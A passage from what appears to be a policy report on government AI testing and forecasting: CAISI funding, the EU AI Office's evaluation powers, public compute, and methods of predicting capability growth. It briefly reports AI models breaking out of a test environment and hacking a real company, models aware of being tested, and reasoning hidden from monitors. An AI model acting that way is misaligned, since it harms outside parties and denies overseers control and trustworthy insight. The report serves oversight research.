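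The table compares these sums with three yardsticks. IFP's figures come to about $457,000 per staff member, including computing and overheads, and the second column applies that rate to the other budgets. The third column assumes that CAISI spends everything on the set of 100 very long tasks, which would cost between $200,000 and $1.2 million per run at AISI's prices. The last column uses Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour.

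| Annual budget | Staff at IFP's rate | Sets of very long tests | Equivalent in Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | about 22 | 8 to 50 | about 2 hours |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | about 44 | 17 to 100 | about 4½ hours |
| $84 million (IFP) | 184 | 70 to 420 | about 19 hours |

The comparison with Anthropic is not very useful for setting a budget, since CAISI doesn't have to train models. The middle columns matter more. A $10 million budget easily covers ordinary tests at 50 million tokens, since tokens for 40 models would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Very long tests cost much more. Running the large set on ten models a year in each of CAISI's three fields would take 30 sets and cost $6 million to $36 million, so even at the lowest price it would use up more than half the present budget. The developers could remove most of this cost by giving CAISI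 the tokens for free, and perhaps they do, but then CAISI can test only as much as the companies it is testing are willing to pay for.

H.R. 9363 would also establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre could sign voluntary agreements for both classified and unclassified evaluations, so it could take on work that the June order gave to NSA. It would have to assess American and foreign models, follow trends in AI, and report to Congress every year on its budget, its shortage of staff and any dangerous abilities it expected to emerge. The bill would allow a few appointments outside the usual federal pay rules.

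The centre would have no power to regulate, and the bill would bar every government in the United States from regulating a company's related activities on the basis of what the company tells the centre. Companies will share more on those terms. But if a developer gave the centre its own test results showing that its safeguards don't work, a state regulator could not act on them, and the public would learn of them only if the developer agreed. The centre could publish its own evaluations when it saw fit, although it isn't obvious how to separate a company's information from the centre's findings.

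IFP cares more about what CAISI may do with its budget than about the budget's size. It wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading companies, pay for safety work there and report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. It also wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, and NSA to concentrate on network security and help companies protect themselves. CAISI would become the government's central evaluator, reversing the arrangement in the June order. The advantage is that one office could test for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. But staff who work inside the companies and distribute money to them may find it harder to judge them.

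Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the funding may have to wait for the next Congress.

### The dispute over secrecy

Officials told Protect Democracy that they were withholding the framework and related records because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a 2015 law protects information shared for cybersecurity, the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and the draft order contains privileged advice.

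These reasons justify withholding some of the material much better than the rest. The test questions clearly have to stay secret, partly because they could show foreign governments which attacks NSA knows about. The customer lists are real commercial secrets. It is harder to see the danger in a seven-page description of who submits what to whom, and when. Constantin reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Yet in October officials claimed the exemption for classified information, among others, to withhold the framework. Either the August report was mistaken or someone has classified the framework since.

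*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) makes Protect Democracy's case that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. This overstates the June order, which leaves the decision to release with the developer. It is a more accurate description of the export-control action, but without the framework, outsiders can't tell how much the order and that action really differ.

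Some of the criticism comes from the president's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside NSA and publish as much as possible. Budd supports NSA's role but argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). DeepSeek is an unusually easy case for publication, because a warning about it reveals no American company's secrets. Britain's AISI provides better evidence for publishing findings about American models. It published how many attempts Mythos Preview needed to take over a simulated company network, without publishing the tasks themselves, and defenders learned from the results how urgently they needed to prepare.

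In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to check NSA's work without making it public. She objects that NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and Defense Department contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners so that a hospital or a water company could check whether it qualified.

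The second proposal could be adopted immediately at almost no cost, and it would keep the customer lists secret. The first is more doubtful because the research centres, though independent of the AI companies, depend on the Defense Department, which includes NSA. The scientists who reviewed the nuclear simulation programme faced the same objection about their ties to the Energy Department, but still produced an openly critical report. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. If the assessor worked on each model, that time would have to come out of the 30 days. It would be more practical for the centres to check the benchmarks and the threshold between releases, when no developer is waiting for an answer.

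## The European AI Office: legal power to demand access

American testers can examine a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal right to demand a company's documents, test its models and require it to fix them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The EU passed the AI Act, which gives the Office these powers, in 2024, a year before the Office sought contractors to help it build tests.

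### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

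On H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, that much training takes:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 25 billion seconds, or about 7 million GPU hours

At $3 an hour per chip, renting the chips would cost about $21 million. Colossus could do the work in a day and a half. The largest training runs probably passed ten times this amount of computing power in 2025, so the threshold also covers models well behind the frontier.

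A threshold based on training compute can also miss dangerous models. A small model distilled from a larger one may stay under it, and it doesn't count inference compute. The European Commission can designate such models individually, using criteria such as their capabilities, their number of users or the tools they can operate. It has also said that it may adjust the threshold or add others. It can do this through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

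One big advantage of compute as a legal trigger is that a company knows the number in advance. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can give notice before training ends because they allocate compute before it starts. The Commission may therefore hear of a model well before the public does, and it collects figures that could also help with forecasting. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission still depends on the company's own count because it doesn't measure the compute itself.

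### How an evaluation would run

*Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and other information, and *Article 92* lets the Office test the model. The practical details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Suppose that the Office suspects a company of understating how well its model can hack. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

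1. The Commission asks for the company's safety documents and test results. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for misleading answers. The Office may talk to the company first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the company is complying, the Office can move to an evaluation. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case it first consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
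3. The Commission sends the company a decision that specifies what access it wants, why and by when. It can ask for an API, the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, or anything else the company's own employees can use.
4. The company opens the access. If the Commission requires it, the company also switches off the logs that would show what the testers are doing.
5. The Office's staff, or outside experts whom the Commission appoints, run the tests.
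6. If they find a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

In an urgent case the Commission can act on first evidence of a breach and keep a model off the market while it investigates.

Two of these rules address weaknesses in the American arrangement. The Commission can set a minimum throughput instead of accepting whatever the developer offers, so it could order enough capacity for the 200 or so agents needed for a ten-day run of very long tests. The rule on logs protects the test questions, although the Commission would have to trust that the company had switched the logs off, or inspect its systems to check.

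The procedure is weaker on timing because Article 92 has no equivalent of the American order's 30-day period. A company could release a model while the Office was still waiting for its documents. The early notice that Article 52 requires would help only if the Office started asking questions as soon as the notice arrived.

### Who would pay for the tokens

The implementing regulation doesn't specify who pays for the compute, so it is unclear whether a company can charge the Commission for testing its model through an API. The regulation forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could plausibly argue that a high price or a cap on free tokens is such a constraint. A company could just as plausibly reply that the law requires it to give access, but not for free.

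The answer matters more to the Office than to the company. At AISI's prices, the tokens for a set of very long tests would cost $200,000 to $1.2 million. That is tiny compared with a fine of 3% of turnover, but the Office's contracts for outside testing total only about €9 million.

The Commission pays for its own part of the testing. Its tender notice for those contracts, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, includes software for testing agents and "Cloud infrastructure support", which would presumably cover the sandboxes. If the Commission demanded a copy of the weights, it would also need chips to run them.

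### What the Office has done with its powers

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change these powers. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51, 52, 91 or 92. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also put the Office in charge of supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

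Before August the Office had to rely on companies' goodwill, with mixed results. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to the company's models, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed", IAPP reported. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe.

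The Office first used its formal powers on 24 August, when it sent companies a letter headed "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Regnier said the Commission was only asking for information at this stage (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92.

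The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This saves time, but those developers are likely to include the ones with the most capable models, and informal talks lack a formal request's deadline and threat of fines for misleading answers.

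A regulator that relies on requests also has to know what to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. The SEC had a similar problem after the flash crash.

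The Commission held talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which had disclosed hacking incidents of its own (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and, as Fortune (2026) reports, reserves the right to interview company staff. Staff could use the channel to tell the Office where to look, if they know it exists and trust it.

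Going four months without demanding access doesn't necessarily mean the Office was timid. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a formal case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Article 92 also allows an evaluation to check a company's compliance only if documents aren't enough, so the Office had reason to ask for documents first.

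### Contractors and scientists

The Office advertised for outside help in 2025, in a tender worth €9,080,000 (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due that August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The Commission divided the work into six lots:

| Lot | Subject |
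|---|---|
| 1 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| 2 | cyberattacks |
| 3 | loss of control over AI |
| 4 | harmful manipulation |
| 5 | sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democracy |
| 6 | software, cloud support and methods for testing agents |

For the first five, contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how capable it would have to be. They then build tests, add suitable public ones, and brief the Office on new models and incidents. The Office can also order larger studies, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when they use a model.

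A group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI won the first lot and will work for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its partners, SecureBio, also has a contract to build biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio (2026)). Technopolis, the consultancy that forecast British demand for compute, is working on sociotechnical risks (Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026)).

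If all six contracts last three years, the Office spends about €3 million a year on them, or roughly €500,000 per lot. CAISI has $10 million a year, but that also has to cover staff. At the higher of AISI's two prices, the tokens for three sets of very long tests would cost about as much as all six lots do in a year.

Christoph calls the Office "significantly underresourced" for its task and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The unit with the new powers had 36 people in July, and the Commission has responded by adding 38 people to the Office. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix with money. SecureBio's two contracts may save effort, since they let Europe and America learn from the same specialists. But both governments may miss a danger if those specialists overlook it.

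Relying on contractors can also create conflicts of interest. Before appointing an expert to carry out a formal evaluation, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify the expert. An automatic ban would guarantee more independence but could exclude people who learned to test frontier models by testing them for developers. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if doubts prove serious. The Commission will keep its tests private.

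The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. They can issue the alerts that may lead to an evaluation, ask the Commission to request information from a company, and carry out evaluations themselves. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to help with testing.

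### Europe's public supercomputers

The EU spends far more on computers than on testing AI. EuroHPC's €7 billion budget averages €1 billion a year, so a little over three days of that spending would cover the Office's entire testing tender. Academics, public bodies and companies can all apply for time on EuroHPC's machines, but companies must agree to publish their results, as Nagar and Eaves explain.

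EuroHPC's most powerful machine for AI is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER could train a model at the AI Act's threshold in about 12 days if it did nothing else. It is one of the AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with help for researchers, start-ups and industry. Nagar and Eaves wrote in August 2025 that the EU planned to have 15 AI Factories by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity.

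On 28 July 2026, five days before the Office gained its powers, EuroHPC invited companies to propose much larger facilities, called AI gigafactories. Each must have the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s, and the larger ones at least 100,000. Even 100,000 would be half of what Colossus had in March 2025. Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, while EuroHPC and the participating states commit to buying a share of the computing time.

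The call lists "public authorities" among the intended users, alongside researchers and businesses, but its description of the programme's aims mentions neither the AI Office nor AI testing. The Office also does not seem to have a reserved share of JUPITER or the other EuroHPC machines, whereas Britain has at least promised AISI its own track.

Nagar and Eaves ask whether public compute should serve only those who create public goods, such as knowledge, or also start-ups and industry. The AI Factories serve both groups, in line with a 2024 report on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. EuroHPC says Europe needs its own computing power to stay competitive and to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign law. Those are reasonable aims for an industrial programme, and EuroHPC could pursue them while reserving a little computing time for the regulator.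 One percent of JUPITER is about 240 H100-equivalents, enough to run 15 copies of a large open-weight model at 16 chips each.

A closed model would be harder to host. The Commission can now demand a company's weights, but a research supercomputer with hundreds of outside users is a poor place to keep them. The gigafactories may suit this work better, because the call requires them to provide secure environments for users and keep data under EU jurisdiction. But their operators could be competitors of the company whose model the Office wanted to test, so the Office would need a part of the machine that the operator couldn't see into. EuroHPC and the participating states could ask for that, and for a fixed number of computing hours, in the contracts they haven't signed yet.

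## Forecasting AI progress from inside government

Testing shows a government what a model can do now. Officials also want to know what future models will be able to do, because water companies need months to strengthen their defences and parliaments often need years to pass a law. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments collect this kind of information themselves. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, and Jack Clark at Anthropic.

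### The monitoring proposal and what followed

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems on the market continuously, follow research through publications and benchmarks, and record who controls the talent, data and compute. They saw facial recognition testing as an example to follow. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred commercial systems and documented how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Repeating such tests would let governments track changes over time. Officials who knew where companies were using large amounts of compute could also guess who would soon have a powerful model.

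They wanted governments to set the goals and keep the core data themselves, partly so that civil servants would learn the subject. They also warned that a measurement body could produce figures that no decision-maker needs.

Britain's AISI comes closest to the proposal. It has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice for businesses. In their paper, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets, but AISI tests models before release and asks companies to switch off filters.

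The paper also predicted that, without monitoring, AI systems would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried laws. The American government's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits that description, but CAISI and NSA already had access to Mythos Preview in April. The information they had did not prevent the confusion, which suggests that Whittlestone and Clark were right to worry about the link between measuring and deciding.

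### Predicting a large training run from small ones

Developers begin by pretraining a model to predict the next token of a text. They measure its error as "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss usually falls with training compute along a power law:

L(C) = aC^(−α) + c

L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α (alpha) sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

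Suppose that a developer trains three small models with the same method and gets these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.40 |
| 10^22 | 1.20 |
| 10^23 | 1.04 |

The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so the second drop is 0.8 times the first. Under the power law, every further tenfold increase in compute shrinks the drop by the same factor:

10^(−α) = 0.8, so α ≈ 0.097

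all drops after the first model = 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1.00

c = 1.40 − 1.00 = 0.40

If C counts compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, a is 1.00. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 100,000 units, so the forecast is:

L = 1.00 × 100,000^(−0.097) + 0.40 ≈ 0.73

The three small runs need about 77,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $230,000 at $3 an hour. The large run would cost more than $200 million. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

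The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model had scored 1.05 instead of 1.04, the same calculation would give 0.79. Developers therefore train more than three small models.

A government could afford these runs, but they would only predict how the government's own method scales up. The constants depend on the data, the model's design and many details of training, which companies keep secret. To forecast a company's next model this way, officials would need the results of the company's own small runs.

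### Why loss does not translate into abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have nothing to do with any dangerous skill. Even a steady improvement in the relevant skill can look like a sudden jump. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%.

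Developers also train models further after pretraining, mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good results. This training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' loss on a sample of its own source code, and Anthropic replied with its own figures in December. The table shows OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives both sets of figures.

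| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A forecaster who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 and seen no difference between GPT-4o and o1. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously.

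Loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the first line from o3 in 2025 gives a loss of 0.70 in about 2034. OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732 and, at the newer rate, would reach 0.70 in two or three months. The power law describes how more compute lowers loss for one training method, so forecasters can't use it to predict the arrival of a better method. Part of the acceleration may also come from OpenAI's measurement, which used a small sample of code.

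OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A government with less information is unlikely to know either.

### Counting chips and training compute

A forecaster can also start from the hardware. Anyone who knows how many chips a company used, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the size of a training run. For 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, the calculation is:

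25,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Forecasting AI progress takes little computing power, and a spreadsheet is enough. Getting the inputs is harder, but cloud companies already have many of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider recognise a large training run and measure its compute without reading the customer's code. The provider could not tell what data the customer trained on or whether a particular safety test had taken place.

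Counting chips works well for estimating how much computing power AI companies will have, since new data centres take time to build. It works less well for predicting how capable their models will be, because better software lets companies train more capable models on the same chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with about 10^25 in two years. A forecaster who watches only the largest training runs would miss the companies that catch up using smaller runs. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by combining its capability index with records of training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

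Recent evidence suggests that software has become very important. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes later training such as RL, but Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, thinks the largest models probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

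Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, 机器之心 reports. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. The total number of chips a company uses may therefore be a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run.

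### Repeating the same tests

The most direct method is to give the same tasks to each new model and extend the trend. AISI does this with its time horizon for hacking, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. From a horizon of one hour, the two rates lead to very different dates for a 40-hour task, which takes about 5.3 doublings:

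5.3 × 8 months ≈ 42 months

5.3 × 4.7 months ≈ 25 months

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. It had based its 4.7-month doubling time on only a few models, but the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. METR's software engineering tests imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

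These estimates all assume a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the fitted trend is about 60% steeper when each task gets 50 million. It is easy to see why a small budget lowers the estimate of what a model can do. It lowers the estimate of speed too, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose that the best model of last year and the best of this year had these horizons:

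| Budget per task | Last year | This year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2.0 |
| 50 million tokens | 1 hour | about 9 hours | 3.2 |

The small budget halves last year's horizon but cuts this year's by more than three-quarters, so it understates the number of doublings between them. A forecaster with the small budget would calculate a doubling time of 6 months, when the models' ability with ample tokens was doubling in under 4. The error grows with each year of the forecast.

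A forecaster should run the tests at both budgets, and the cost is modest. At AISI's average of $10 a run with the larger budget, giving twelve models five attempts at each of its 107 cyber tasks would cost about $64,000 (12 × 107 × 5 × $10). Keeping older models available may be harder, since a company can withdraw a closed model when the government has tested it only at the small budget.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2%. Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because some of the questions contain errors. A forecaster who extended that curve would wrongly conclude that progress had almost stopped. AISI has a similar problem with its cyber tasks. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every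 time. AISI needs longer tasks to measure the next models, and experts have to write each one and estimate how long it takes a person.

Different sets of tests can also give different results on whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. In August 2026, according to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup, while Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend from its Mythos models.

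The same method can show when dangerous abilities will spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched the closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with today's frontier abilities and no safeguards. The estimate is rough, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

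Open models can also make a given attack cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, although the cheaper model did not get as far. An expensive test of a frontier model therefore gives some indication of what people with little money will be able to do later.

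### What companies have to report

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about any training run using more than 10^26 FLOP, including runs they were still planning. Reports of planned runs would have helped forecasters because they would have arrived months before the models. Officials also began writing rules that would make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, as Heim and colleagues describe. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

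European law now provides the best compute data, because companies have to notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, companies above the threshold must report serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from models they use internally. These disclosures can alert officials to a particular danger, but they don't provide the regular series of compute figures and test scores that a forecaster needs.

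A compute threshold rests on a forecast that dangerous models will need at least that much compute. McCandlish's disclosure shows that very capable models can stay below 10^26 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that the US lower its threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to cover more Claude models than competitors' models, because Anthropic believes its training is unusually efficient. A lower threshold would help for a while, but if methods keep improving, legislators would have to keep lowering it.

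### Stronger models inside the companies

Tests of released models show where the frontier was some months ago. Anthropic's figures give an idea of the delay:

| Anthropic model | Date (2026) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
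| Internal model | November | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. By then its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one. The public Fable models gained 9.5 points between June and November, or 1.9 a month, so the internal lead equalled between three and four months of progress at that rate.

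This matters most if companies use their internal models to build better ones, because any speedup in AI progress would appear inside the company first. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing the model existed. It recommends that governments require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who speak out.

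CAISI's agreements already give the American government access to some unreleased models, but each company decides what to offer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three further measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk staff. This would provide better forecasting data than any law now requires, but companies would be providing it voluntarily and could stop.

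### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that all developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely next tokens. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

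Perplexity has real advantages for a forecaster. It doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before starting RL, so it gives early notice of a stronger model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with using it as a limit:

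- It misses everything that models learn through RL.
- A developer could make it look worse on purpose, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining, and lose almost nothing commercially.
- Companies might respond to a limit by using smaller pretrained models and much heavier RL, which Kaplan thinks is riskier.

Kaplan offers some evidence for the last point from four Claude models that went through similar later training. The larger the pretrained model, the less it misbehaved in automated tests. He calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

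Much of Kaplan's case is against using perplexity as a limit, rather than against measuring it. A company has little reason to distort a figure that only informs a forecast, but a strong reason to distort one that decides whether it may continue training. A government that wants perplexity data for forecasting might therefore do better not to use it in regulation.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their error per token. Suppose that two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total error of 18. If one divides the sentence into 20 tokens and the other into 24, they get:

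18 ÷ 20 = 0.90

18 ÷ 24 = 0.75

The solution is to divide by the number of characters instead and test every model on the same text. A public agency could hold a private collection of text for this purpose and ask each company to run its pretrained models on it. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 trillion FLOP per token. Ten million tokens would therefore take only about 14 GPU hours, so the agency would need the companies' cooperation much more than chips.

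### How official forecasts have fared

Governments have published few AI forecasts specific enough to check. In an October 2023 assessment, the British government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. AISI's tests support this judgment. No model it tested up to February 2026 completed more than 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack in any single attempt.

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated network. That network had no defenders, so this result alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but two OpenAI models also hacked into a real company, Hugging Face. Progress seems to have been faster than the NCSC expected. However, "unlikely" in British intelligence assessments usually means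 a chance of about 25% to 35%. Events judged unlikely should therefore happen roughly three times in ten, so one surprise is only weak evidence that the forecasters judged poorly.

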